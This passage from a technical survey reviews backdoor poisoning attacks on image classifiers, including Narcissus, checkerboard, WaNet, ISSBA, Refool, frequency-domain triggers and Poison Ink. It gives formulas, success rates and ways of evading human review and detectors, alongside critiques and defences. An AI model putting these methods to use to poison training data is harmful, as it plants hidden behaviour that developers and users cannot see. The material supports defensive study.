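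The last row gives the best result from four ways of weighing the two criteria. The best way differed between the triggers, so an attacker would have to try several or guess. The size of the gain for the patch is also uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives 20.5% for random selection at the same poisoning rate, but the selected images did far better than either figure for random selection. On CIFAR-100, with 100 poisoned images, selection raised the patch's ASR from 7.5% to as much as 80.5%.

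The attacker can also hide the trigger by choosing which images to poison. A black patch is hard to see in a picture whose corner is already dark, and a blended pattern is harder to see on a busy background. Wu and colleagues ranked images by how little the trigger changed them. They also changed the trigger's colours, for example by blending the pattern more strongly into the blue channel and less into the green, because people notice changes in blue less. The patch had an ASR of 86.2% when they combined difficult images with the new colours. When they also required the trigger to be hard to see, the ASR fell to 77.7%, because the images in which the trigger was least noticeable were not always the most difficult ones.

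Choosing difficult images made the largest difference when the attacker could poison very few. Wu and colleagues report that Narcissus reached an attack success rate of 96.1% on CIFAR-10 with two poisoned images. Someone who checked half of the target class would have about a one in four chance of missing both.

### A trigger from a formula

Most of these methods require the attacker to train a surrogate or search for a perturbation. Yang and colleagues asked which fixed pattern should stand out most from natural photographs if the attacker has no data at all. Let *g* be a pattern with values between −1 and 1, the same in all three colours, and let ε be its strength. If Σ is the covariance matrix of natural images, which describes how their pixel values vary together, the separation between clean images and images with the pattern is

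$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\; g^{\top}\Sigma^{-1} g .$$

The value is large when the pattern changes an image in a way that photographs rarely differ from one another. To calculate it, the attacker would need Σ. Yang and colleagues replace its inverse with a simple assumption, namely that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike. The problem then becomes

$$\max_{-1\le g_i\le 1}\;\; \lambda\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2,$$

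with positive constants λ and β, where each pixel's neighbours are those above, below, left and right of it. No term in the first sum can exceed 4, and none in the second can exceed 1. A checkerboard of single pixels, alternating between +1 and −1, reaches both limits everywhere. It is therefore the solution whatever the constants are, and the only other solution is the same board with the signs reversed.

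The formula may also explain why SIG is weak. Neighbouring pixels in SIG's soft vertical stripes differ little from left to right and not at all from top to bottom. For six stripes across an image 32 pixels wide, the first sum is about a thirteenth of the checkerboard's.

The result depends on the assumption about neighbours and doesn't prove that a network will learn the pattern. Yang and colleagues test that separately by training networks. The following table shows the ASR when the trigger is as strong in the triggered images as in the poisoned ones. CelebA-8 contains faces sorted into eight classes, and IN-100 contains 100 ImageNet classes. The limit on the change was 16 steps for IN-100 and 10 for the others.

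| Attack | CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned images | CIFAR-100, 50 | CelebA-8, 20 | IN-100, 520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | 0.6% | 0.2% | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| SIG | 0.4% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 0.1% |
| Narcissus | 0.5% | 11.4% | 8.3% | 10.3% |
| Checkerboard | 95.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 83.8% |

Clean networks gave the target label to at most 5.2% of images with the checkerboard, so the poisoned networks learned the trigger from the poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image was enough for an ASR of 74.4%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network learns the trigger only when the correctly labelled object is difficult to recognise. Perhaps the network learns such a regular pattern early in training, before it can recognise the object reliably.

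The low figures for the other attacks reflect the tight limits. Wu and colleagues got an ASR of 96.1% from Narcissus with two selected images, while Yang and colleagues got 0.5% with 20 random ones. Tajalli and colleagues let Narcissus change colour values by up to 16 steps in training and 48 at test time. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test limited both to 10 steps, and raising the limit to 15 for the triggered images increased Narcissus's ASR only to 1.0%. The table shows which attack does best under those limits, not how well each works at the strength its designers intended.

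The checkerboard also has drawbacks. On IN-100, the 520 poisoned images were only 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class, and cutting them to 460 lowered the ASR from 83.8% to 59.2%. On a small vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 35.8% with 20 poisoned images and 53.6% with 100. Doubling the trigger's strength at test time raised the ASR with 100 images to 94.6%. The pattern's regularity also leaves a trace, since all of its energy lies at a single spatial frequency, the highest that an image can hold.

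### Poison in generated images

Some developers enlarge a small training set with synthetic pictures from an image generator. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who poisons these pictures. Earlier triggers worked poorly on photographs and worse on generated images. The best of them, Narcissus, had an average attack success rate (ASR) over six datasets of 18.4% with generated images and 25.3% without.

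Their explanation, which draws on Turner and colleagues' idea, is that the network relied less on the trigger because the generated objects were easier to recognise. On a ten-class ImageNet collection, a clean network shown target-class images with the attacker's trigger added had an average confidence in the true label of 0.33 for photographs and 0.45 for generated images.

Xiang and colleagues instead add the trigger while the generator is making the picture. Stable Diffusion, the generator they used, works on a compressed description *z* of the image and removes noise from it step by step. The attack changes this description partway through,

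$$z' = (1+w)\,z + b,$$

and chooses *w* and *b* so that a surrogate assigns the resulting pictures to the target class. The remaining steps turn the altered description into an ordinary-looking picture, and in an inspection test people could not reliably pick it out.

The average ASR was 71.7%, ranging from 39.9% on a collection with 196 types of car to 98.3% on a small version of CIFAR-10. To get this improvement, the attacker poisoned a large share of the target class, 20%, each time. The difficulty of the objects also doesn't seem to fully explain the improvement. With the new trigger, the clean network's confidence on the ImageNet collection was 0.38, higher than the 0.33 for earlier triggers on photographs. Yet the new attack had an ASR of 72.4%, compared with 40.9% for the best earlier attack on photographs.

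### Untouched images with altered labels

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes the reverse case, in which a company collects its own images but pays an outside firm to label them. The attacker works for that firm and can change labels but not images. The trigger must therefore be a property that some of the images already have.

The attack gives every image a score based on a small square *S* in its bottom right corner:

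$$g(x)=\sum_{c}\;\sum_{(i,j)\in S} K_{ij}\,x_{c,ij}.$$

The sum runs over the three colours *c* and the pixels in the square, and *K* is a grid of weights that can be random. The attacker gives the target label to the 5% of images with the highest scores. A network can learn this rule easily because its filters also calculate weighted sums of neighbouring pixels. To trigger the backdoor later, the attacker changes the corner slightly to raise the score above the threshold. Some images already score high enough and need no change.

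On CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 square, the backdoored ResNet-20 gave the target label to 89.9% of the images from other classes that naturally had a high score. For images whose corners the attacker had to alter, the ASR was only 48.2%. At a poisoning rate of 2%, most of the altered images failed, although many of the natural ones still worked. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* points out that attacks with correct labels also tend to need more poisoned data than dirty-label attacks and still reach a lower ASR. Giving up control of either the images or the labels therefore makes a backdoor harder to plant.

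Comparing the training images with the originals cannot reveal this attack, because the images are unchanged. But a reviewer who looked at a dozen training images labelled "frog", the target class in these tests, would almost certainly notice wrong labels. About nine tenths of the 2,500 selected images would show something else, so nearly a third of the images labelled "frog" would be mislabelled. According to the paper, however, the wrong labels are hard to notice because the relabelled images come from all the other classes and show no obvious pattern.

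## Reflections, warps and triggers that differ from image to image, 2020–2022

Until 2020, attackers who wanted to hide a trigger mostly made it faint, and nearly all of them put the same pattern on every image. Later attacks dropped one or both of these practices. A trigger can change an image a lot and still be hard to notice if the result looks like something a camera might produce, such as a reflection in a window. It can also differ from image to image, as long as the network can learn what the versions have in common.

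### Reflections in glass

A photograph taken through a window often shows a second scene faintly laid over the first. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, used this as the trigger in an attack called Refool. (They are a different team from the one behind the Trojaning attack.) They add a reflected picture *r* to the photograph *x*:

$$\tilde x = x + k * r ,$$

where ∗ slides a small grid of weights *k* across *r*, as a network does with its filters. The grid determines the kind of reflection. For a reflected scene in sharp focus, *k* is a single number between 0.05 and 0.4 that makes *r* fainter. For a scene out of focus, *k* also blurs it. Thick glass reflects the scene more than once, so there *k* adds two copies a few pixels apart.

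The reflected pictures are ordinary photographs from a public collection. Liu, Ma and colleagues started with 5,000 of them and repeatedly trained a model on poisoned images of German traffic signs. They counted how many images each reflection caused the model to assign to the target class, kept the 200 most effective reflections, and used the same 200 on every other dataset.

Refool requires control of only the training data, and it keeps the labels correct. With reflections added to 20% of the target class, its ASR ranged from 75.2% to 91.7% on five datasets of traffic signs, faces and objects, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.1 percentage points. In the same tests, the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues reached 46% to 79%, the stripes of SIG 52% to 73%, and the BadNets patch 11% to 43%. Most other studies report close to 100% for BadNets, so its low results here are probably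 due more to the test set-up than to the patch.

The reflection visibly alters the image. On the German signs, the poisoned images had an average PSNR of 25.0 dB, slightly lower than with Tajalli and colleagues' pasted patch. A reviewer can see the reflection but could assume it was there when the photo was taken. That explanation becomes less convincing if the reviewer compares classes and finds that a fifth of the images of one kind of sign, but hardly any of the others, seem to have been photographed through glass.

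The experiment also doesn't show whether the network learned to respond to new reflections, because the triggered images carried reflections from the same 200 pictures as the poisoned ones. If it did, unaltered photographs taken through windows would also activate the backdoor. An ordinary test set might contain too few such photographs for the owner to notice.

### A generator that makes a trigger for each image

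Neural Cleanse searches for one pattern that works on every image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, designed a backdoor without such a pattern. A small network *g* takes an image and produces a trigger for it, which the attacker adds with the masked replacement formula of BadNets. The trigger for one image should have no effect on another.

The attacker trains *g* and the classifier together. About a tenth of the time, the classifier gets an image with its own trigger and the target label. Another tenth of the time, it gets an image with a trigger made for a different image, along with the correct label. The remaining images are unaltered. The mismatched examples teach the classifier to output the target label only when the trigger was made for that image.

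Left to itself, *g* would settle on one pattern for all images. The training therefore adds a penalty for every pair of images *x* and *x′*,

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{\|x-x'\|}{\|g(x)-g(x')\|},$$

which is large when two different pictures get similar triggers.

Nguyen and Tran tested the attack on CIFAR-10 without each of these parts in turn. Without the mismatched examples, a trigger made for one image worked on nearly all others, and Neural Cleanse gave the network an anomaly index of 9.43, far above its threshold of 2. Without the penalty, *g* produced the same pattern for every image. The classifier then had to give images with that pattern both the target label and their true label, and its accuracy stayed at 10%, no better than guessing.

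Only an attacker who controls training can use this design, because the generator and the classifier have to be trained together. The design also does little to hide the trigger. Nguyen and Tran call their trigger patterns "unnatural" and name more realistic ones as future work.

The triggers are robust to blurring, however. When Nguyen and Tran slightly blurred the CIFAR-10 test images, clean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 69.3%, but the ASR stayed above 99%. The ASR could have stayed high because the network gives the target label to many blurred images, with or without a trigger. But they also trained a version in which the trigger shifts each class to the next one, so no single label could produce a high score. With the same blur, 66.6% of triggered images got the intended label, close to the 68.4% of ordinary images that the network still classified correctly. The blur evidently made the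 objects harder to recognize but left the triggers working.

### A smooth warp

A year later, Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, described a trigger that adds nothing to the picture. WaNet moves the existing contents slightly, as if someone had printed the photograph on a rubber sheet and pulled it gently in several directions. A warp field *M* lists, for every position in the new picture, how far away in the original to look for its colour:

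$$\tilde x(i,j) = x\big(i+M^{(1)}_{ij},\; j+M^{(2)}_{ij}\big).$$

A field with independent shifts at every pixel would scramble the image. WaNet therefore begins with a coarse grid of control points, 4×4 in the main experiments, and gives each point a random vertical and horizontal shift *r*. It scales these so that their average size is a chosen strength *s*:

$$P = s\,\frac{r}{\text{mean}\,|r|}.$$

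Upsampling then fills in the shifts for pixels between the control points by smooth interpolation, so neighbouring pixels shift by nearly the same amount. The last step limits shifts near the border so that pixels don't take their colour from outside the picture. The attacker generates the field once and applies it to every image. At the strength Nguyen and Tran used, shifts at the control points average at most about half a pixel.

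A position that falls between two pixels gets a mixture of their colours. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have brightness 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, and each takes its new value from half a pixel further right. The first remains at 0.2 and the third at 0.8, but the second, next to the edge, becomes 0.5. A warp thus changes edges but not the even surfaces on which faint noise is easiest to see. The same field also produces different pixel changes in every picture, because each picture has its edges in different places. (In a test with trained viewers, people misjudged WaNet's images far more often than those of older attacks.)

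Ordinary poisoned training, in which warped images were given the target label, produced a high attack success rate. However, the trigger pattern Neural Cleanse recovered from such a network was a few scattered points. Nguyen and Tran concluded that the network had learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp. These may include the slight blurring of edges caused by interpolation, which nearly any warp would produce.

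They therefore added a "noise mode". Besides the 10% of images with the trigger, another 20% get the same field plus a random shift at each pixel and keep their correct labels. Both groups contain traces of interpolation, so those traces no longer predict the target label, and the network has to learn the particular warp.

The table compares WaNet with the earlier generator. The last column is a control, giving the accuracy on images that carry a trigger made for a different image or, for WaNet, a randomly disturbed warp.

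| Attack | Dataset | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy with the wrong trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware | CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 99.3% | 88.2% |
| Input-aware | German traffic signs | 99.3% | 99.8% | 96.8% |
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 99.6% | 93.6% |
| WaNet | German traffic signs | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.0% |

The input-aware classifier distinguishes matching triggers from mismatched ones less reliably on CIFAR-10, where a mismatched trigger lowers its accuracy by more than six percentage points, compared with less than one for WaNet. WaNet also works consistently across random warping fields. Eight of them gave an average attack success rate of 99.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

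Nguyen and Tran also displayed 50 ordinary and 50 triggered images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The network classified 98% of the ordinary images correctly and gave the target label to 96% of the triggered ones. The test was small, but the result is surprising because one would not expect a half-pixel shift to survive a phone camera.

WaNet also assumes that the attacker controls training. But networks trained without its noise mode had similar clean accuracy and attack success rates, so the attacker needs that control mainly to keep Neural Cleanse from finding the backdoor.

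### A string hidden by an encoder

In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) set out to make triggers that differ between images but require the attacker only to poison the data. Their attack, ISSBA, uses steganography, as did the 2019 attack that hid text in images. The earlier attack changed the same bits in every image, but ISSBA uses a network to determine where the changes go.

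An encoder *E* receives an image *x* and a short string *s*, for example the name of the target label, and returns a slightly altered image. A decoder *D* then has to read the string from that image. The attacker trains the two together on clean pictures to make the following sum small:

$$d\big(E(x,s),\,x\big) + \lambda\, L\big(D(E(x,s)),\,s\big).$$

The term *d* combines several measures of visible difference, including the L2 norm and LPIPS, and the other term measures the decoder's errors. The encoder adapts the noise to each image. The attacker runs the encoder on some training images, gives them the target label and publishes the dataset. The victim's classifier has no access to the encoder or the string, but it learns to associate the encoder's noise with the target label.

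With 10% of the training set poisoned, the attack success rate was 99.5% on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes and 100% on the faces of 100 people. Clean accuracy was 85.5% on the photographs, compared with 85.8% without poisoning, and 96.5% on the faces, compared with 97.3%.

This attack is more conspicuous than its poisoning rate suggests. The ImageNet training set had 100,000 images, 500 in each class, so the attacker put 10,000 poisoned images under a label that should have 500. Li, Li and colleagues report an ASR above 95% with a rate of 2%, but even at that rate the poisoned images outnumber the class's real ones by about four to one.

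They also tested how specific each trigger is to its image by adding the noise made for one picture to another. On ImageNet, the ASR dropped from 99.5% to 23.3%. On the face images it only dropped to 98.1%, so for faces ISSBA comes close to an ordinary fixed trigger. Li, Li and colleagues suspect this is because faces have similar features. They had also aligned all the faces in the frame, so the encoder may have produced nearly the same noise each time.

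The word "invisible" in the title is also disputable. The PSNR on ImageNet was 27.2 dB, compared with 25.6 dB for a pasted square, and the largest change to a colour value was 83 steps out of 255. Li, Li and colleagues find that their sample images still look natural. *BppAttack* (2022), which presents a competing attack that reduces the number of colour shades, describes an unnatural "black fog" in an ISSBA image.

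### Triggers that fail when they move

While some researchers were making triggers more varied, others found that fixed triggers could become less effective when their position or appearance changed. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks with a 3×3 square in the bottom right corner. Moving the square by two or three pixels after training cut the ASR from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the square also weakened the attack, but brightening it did not.

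A defender who has never seen the trigger can exploit this by altering every image before classifying it. Li, Zhai and colleagues tried flipping images left to right and, separately, shrinking them by a few pixels and filling the gap with a randomly placed black border. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on ResNet-34.

| Attack | Image unchanged | Flipped | Shrunk by 4 pixels and padded |
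|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted square | 100% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Faintly blended square | 100% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Turner and colleagues, four corners | 98.7% | 98.8% | 4.8% |

Flipping an image moves a corner patch to the other side, where the network does not respond to it. This has no effect on the four-corner trigger because it is symmetrical. Shrinking the image stops all three triggers because it changes both the position and the pixels of the pattern. Flipping lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, and shrinking lowered it by about three. Neither requires clean data, retraining or access to the network's weights, so even a customer who rents a classifier over the internet could use them.

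However, these networks were trained with the trigger in only one place, because Li, Zhai and colleagues cropped the training images at random before adding the square. When they randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images during training, the ASR under both defences returned to between 86% and 100%. A victim may unintentionally do the same for a data-only attacker by applying random flips and crops to images that are already poisoned. As defences, flipping and shrinking should therefore work best on a network whose training did not include similar changes.

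Li, Zhai and colleagues also printed triggered images and photographed them from different distances. The networks trained with random changes gave the target label in every example shown in the paper, while the ordinary BadNets networks gave the correct label.

### Unusual frequencies

Spreading a trigger thinly over the image hides it from people but can leave a trace in the image's frequencies. To measure them, one can use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. For an image of *N*×*N* pixels, the strength of the pattern with vertical frequency *u* and horizontal frequency *v* is

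$$X(u,v)=c_u c_v\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\sum_{j=0}^{N-1} x_{ij}\,\cos\frac{\pi(2i+1)u}{2N}\,\cos\frac{\pi(2j+1)v}{2N},$$

where *c*₀ is √(1/*N*) and every other *c* is √(2/*N*). Small values of *u* and *v* stand for broad changes from light to dark, and large values for fine detail. The transform loses nothing, so one can calculate the image back from its coefficients.

For example, a faint trigger could alternately raise and lower pixel values by 0.05 along a row of four pixels that form a smooth gradient of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

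| | Average brightness (*v* = 0) | *v* = 1 | *v* = 2 | Finest detail (*v* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.10 | −0.22 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Gradient with trigger | 1.10 | −0.18 | 0 | 0.08 |

No pixel has changed by more than an eighth of its value, but the coefficient for the finest detail is almost five times as large as before. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so the high frequencies are normally weak and a small addition to them stands out.

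*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) applied frequency analysis to published attacks and found that many of their triggers left severe high-frequency artefacts in images. A patch produces these artefacts because its sharp border cuts across the picture, and noise produces them because it changes neighbouring pixels independently. A simple detector that examined the discrete cosine transform (DCT) of each image reached a detection rate of 98.5% without knowledge of the attack or the network. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (2022) describes the transform as a way to enlarge the trigger's trace before detection.

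Such a detection rate is useful only if the detector raises few false alarms, because poisoned images are rare. Suppose 150 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images carry a patch, and the detector flags 148 of them along with 1% of the clean images, or about 500. Most of the flagged images would be clean, but a reviewer would have to check only about 650 images instead of 50,000.

The finding also explains why a good PSNR does little to protect a trigger from detection. The DCT preserves the L2 norm, a property that *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) uses in its design, so a change has the same size in pixels as in frequencies. PSNR depends only on that size. A detector can also consider which frequencies changed, and the same amount of energy is far more conspicuous among the weak high frequencies than among the strong low ones.

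### Triggers placed in chosen frequencies

Attackers could now choose the frequencies themselves. A frequency trigger transforms the image, alters a few coefficients and transforms it back:

$$\tilde X(u,v) = \begin{cases} X(u,v)+\delta & \text{for the chosen } (u,v)\\ X(u,v) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each coefficient belongs to a wave that covers the whole picture, so changing one coefficient spreads the change over every pixel. In a 32×32 image, adding 0.5 to one coefficient changes each pixel value by at most 0.5 × 2/32, or 0.031, about 8 steps out of 255. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) argues that people hardly notice such changes if they stay below a threshold.

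FTrojan, published in 2022, is an attack of this type. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) describes an attack that selects the frequencies to which the victim's type of network is most sensitive, and proposes two defences that alter the spectrum of incoming images. According to *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, a carelessly chosen frequency trigger still leaves recognisable artefacts in the spectrum. To avoid such artefacts, several later designs, including one in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, keep the change out of the high frequencies.

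High frequencies have another drawback for an attacker, because image files often don't preserve them. JPEG, for instance, computes the DCT of small blocks and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of some step *q*:

$$\hat X = q\cdot \text{round}(X/q).$$

With a step of 0.2, the two rows of four pixels above are stored as the same numbers, which removes the trigger even though nobody looked for it.

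Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, measured how much this matters. They compressed entire poisoned datasets, including the clean images, as would happen if someone stored them and sent them over the internet. They then decompressed the images and trained networks on them. All three attacks in the table have a high ASR without compression.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 |
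|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 12.5% | 30.6% | 10.7% |
| BppAttack | 44.2% | 42.3% | 13.1% |
| WaNet | 77.6% | 72.3% | 16.7% |

FTrojan hardly works on CIFAR-10, and Narcissus, the label-consistent attack, reached only 17.3% on the traffic signs. These figures come from a neural network codec, but JPEG 2000, a conventional format, gave similar results on CIFAR-10, with 12.4% for FTrojan and 75.1% for WaNet.

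WaNet does best on ResNet-18, which Li, Chen and Chen attribute to its use of deformation, since a codec has to keep a picture's edges roughly in place for the picture to stay recognisable. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the same attack dropped to 16.7% on CIFAR-10 with MobileNetV2, a smaller network. The attack also became easier to notice, as the backdoored ResNet-18 classified only 84.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.6% for a clean network. Nguyen and Tran had observed that warped images act as mislabelled data when the warp is too weak for a network to learn, and compression may have had a similar effect.

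The damage depends on how strongly the images are compressed, and Li, Chen and Chen had an interest in showing that it is large, because they then propose attacks that survive compression. Their own triggers also leave a trace. A simple detector trained on the frequencies of one such pattern distinguished images containing it from ordinary ones with 86.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

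### Back to visible objects

Some researchers concluded that a trigger doesn't need to be hard to see if it is plausible. VSSC, an attack from 2023 whose name stands for "visible, semantic, sample-specific and compatible", uses an image generator to add an ordinary object to each picture where it suits the scene. The object is always of the same kind but looks different each time. Because a whole object doesn't consist of fine detail, it should survive blurring and compression much better than faint noise. An attacker can also put a real object in front of a camera, as with the sunglasses in 2017. However, an unaltered photograph that happens to contain the object may also set off the backdoor.

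## Hiding the trigger in an image's edges, 2021–2022

The faintest triggers of 2018 and 2019 were easy to destroy, and people could easily see sturdier ones such as reflections. In *Poison Ink*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to design a trigger that people can't see and that survives flipping, cropping and rotation. They assumed a data-only attacker and hid the trigger as a coloured tint along the outlines of the objects in the image.

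### Why edges

An edge is a line along which the brightness of an image changes sharply. It can mark the border of an object, a bend in its surface, or a change in material or lighting, as *Generating Adversarial Examples with an Optimized Quality* (2020) explains.

The first layers of an image network respond to simple structures such as edges, so a network should easily learn to detect tinted edges. Zhang and colleagues add that a network's final decision often depends more on an object's texture than on its structure, so tinting the edges should hardly disturb ordinary classification. Texture and structure are not entirely separate, though, since fur and grass are full of small edges.

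Edges also move with the object. If someone flips a picture of a plane, the tint stays on the plane's outline. A network that has learned to link tinted edges with the target label can still recognise the trigger, whereas a corner patch often fails when flipped.

Finally, small changes are hard to see at an edge, as faint noise is in foliage. Where brightness jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, a change of 0.02 alters the jump by only 3%. This helps hide the trigger from people, but a change at the edges can still leave a trace in the high frequencies, as many earlier triggers did.

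### Drawing the outline and hiding it

The attack first has to find the edges. By default it uses the Sobel filter, a classic method that *Almost for Free* (2026) also uses, for making adversarial examples. The filter slides two small grids of weights across a grey version of the image:

$$K_x=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_y=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-2&-1\\0&0&0\\1&2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

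The first grid responds to changes from left to right and the second to changes from top to bottom. If their responses at a pixel are *g*ₓ and *g*ᵧ, the strength of the edge there is √(*g*ₓ² + *g*ᵧ²). Where brightness is uniform, both responses are 0. Where two columns of pixels have brightness 0.2 and the next has 0.8, the first grid gives (1 + 2 + 1) × (0.8 − 0.2), or 2.4. The attack can also use the Canny detector, which reduces noise, measures changes in brightness, thins each edge to a line, and discards weak edges that don't connect to strong ones.

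The next step fills the outlines *E*(*x*) with a single colour *c*:

$$p = E(x)\otimes c .$$

The default edge colour is a dull green, with red, green and blue values of 80, 160 and 80. An attacker can use different colours for different target labels. When Zhang and colleagues used ten colours for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the attack success rate for most labels was comparable to that of the one-colour attack, and clean accuracy was 91.9% instead of 93.2%.

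Green outlines pasted onto a photograph would be conspicuous. An injection network *I* therefore takes the photograph and the coloured outline together and returns an altered photograph, *x̃* = *I*(*x*, *p*), that should look like the original. One part of its training penalises the average size of the changes:

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde x - x\|_1 .$$

Another part uses a second network, the discriminator *D*, which examines the image in small patches and estimates the probability that it is unaltered:

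$$L_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}\,\log D(x) + \mathbb{E}\,\log\big(1-D(\tilde x)\big).$$

The discriminator learns to make this value large by telling the two kinds of image apart, and the injection network learns to make it small.

With only these two aims, the injection network would simply return the photograph unchanged. A third network, the extractor *G*, therefore has to recover the coloured outline from the altered image and return a fixed blank map *b* for an untouched one:

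$$L_{\text{ext}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|G(\tilde x)-p\|_2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|G(x)-b\|_2 .$$

An extractor could draw the outlines of any photograph without using data hidden by the injection network. The second term penalises the extractor for drawing outlines from untouched images. Training also varies the outline colour from image to image, so the extractor can produce the correct colour only by decoding what the injection network has hidden.

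Before the altered image reaches the extractor, an interference layer distorts it at random. It may crop, resize, flip and rotate the image, applying each operation with a probability of 0.5. The injection network therefore has to hide the outline in a form that the extractor can still read afterwards. The total loss is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{IN}} + \gamma\, L_{\text{ext}},$$

where *L*_IN combines the two losses for invisibility and γ is 1 by default.

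After 200 passes through the training images, the attacker discards the extractor and the interference layer and uses the injection network to make both the poisoned and the triggered images. This takes far more preparation than SIG's stripes, which need only a formula. The attacker also has to run every triggered image through the network before submitting it, so an object in front of a camera can't serve as the trigger. Zhang and colleagues leave physical-world attacks to future work.

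### Image quality and attack success

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on VGG-19, an older image network, with a poisoning rate of 10%. They used all of CIFAR-10, 13 classes of German traffic signs, 100 ImageNet classes and the faces of 500 people.

| Dataset | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Clean accuracy without poisoning | Clean accuracy with poisoning | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 43.0 dB | 0.996 | 0.0001 | 91.4% | 92.9% | 99.9% |
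| Traffic signs | 38.1 dB | 0.997 | 0.0001 | 87.7% | 88.7% | 98.6% |
| ImageNet | 41.6 dB | 0.992 | 0.0020 | 80.8% | 80.6% | 98.5% |
| Faces | 45.3 dB | 0.992 | 0.0011 | 92.7% | 92.4% | 99.4% |

A PSNR of 43 dB means a typical colour value changes by about 2 steps out of 255. The backdoored networks were slightly more accurate than the clean ones on two of the datasets. Poisoning is unlikely to have improved accuracy, so differences of about a percentage point probably mean little here. The attack also worked on three other types of network, with an ASR of at least 99.8% on CIFAR-10.

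Of the six older attacks in the comparison, only the one that hid text in the image's lowest bits changed the pictures less than Poison Ink as measured by PSNR, with a score of 51 dB. The pasted patch of BadNets had a PSNR of 27 dB on ImageNet, but its SSIM was 0.9921, slightly better than Poison Ink's 0.9915, because SSIM compares images in small windows and a patch leaves most of them unchanged.

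Thirty volunteers familiar with backdoor attacks saw an original image next to its altered copy and had to pick the original. They chose wrongly 53.3% of the time for Poison Ink on ImageNet and 46.7% on CIFAR-10, about the same as guessing. They never mistook an image with a pasted patch for the original. This test is stricter than most inspections, because reviewers usually don't have the original for comparison.

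Zhang and colleagues report 1,500 answers per attack, but their error rates may come from fewer. Every rate they give is a multiple of one sixtieth, which would be unlikely with 1,500 answers. If each rate comes from 60 answers, chance alone could move it by 13 percentage points in either direction.

Poison Ink hides the trigger, but most of the poisoned images still have the wrong label. If 10% of the training images were chosen at random and poisoned, about 4,500 of the 9,500 CIFAR-10 images under the target label would belong to other classes. In the ImageNet subset, about nine in ten images under that label would be wrong. A reviewer who looked at even a few of the images under the target label would notice the errors.

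### After flips, crops and rotations

In the main robustness tests, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker an advantage by randomly transforming the poisoned images during the victim's training, which their data-only attacker can't control. They did the same for the other attacks to keep the comparison fair. They also report CIFAR-10 results without these transformations, in the last two columns of the table, labelled "ordinary training". FTrojan is the frequency attack from 2022.

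| Change to the triggered image | Poison Ink, ImageNet | Poison Ink, CIFAR-10 | Poison Ink, CIFAR-10, ordinary training | FTrojan, CIFAR-10, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Flipped | 98.6% | 99.97% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Shrunk and padded | 98.2% | 83.1% | 39.8% | 10.0% |
| Rotated by 15° | 96.1% | 96.9% | 96.2% | 78.0% |
| Cropped and resized | 96.1% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 9.6% |
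| Average | 97.5% | 93.5% | 83.7% | 59.5% |

Flipping and rotation hardly affect Poison Ink even with ordinary training, as one would expect if the tint moves with the object. Shrinking affects the attack more. It mixes neighbouring pixels, and many edges in a 32-pixel-wide picture are only a pixel or two across, so this probably washes out much of the tint. The ImageNet pictures used here are 224 pixels wide and lose less detail, which may be why the attack does better on them.

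When the victim's training includes transformations, Poison Ink is less robust than SIG and FTrojan. Its average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 93.5%, compared with 99.4% for SIG and 98.2% for FTrojan. SIG's stripes are easy to see, but FTrojan's PSNR was 41.1 dB, close to Poison Ink's 43.0 dB. Poison Ink's advantage over FTrojan therefore depends on the victim training without transformations. On ImageNet, Refool came close to Poison Ink, with an average ASR of 96.3%, but its reflections were plainly visible.

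The comparison may also be unfair to some competing attacks. The hidden-text attack reached only 14.9% on CIFAR-10 even when nobody altered the test images, though its designers had reported 96.6%. Randomly shrinking and rotating the poisoned images during training could have scrambled the hidden bits before the network learned them.

### What the edges and the distortions contribute

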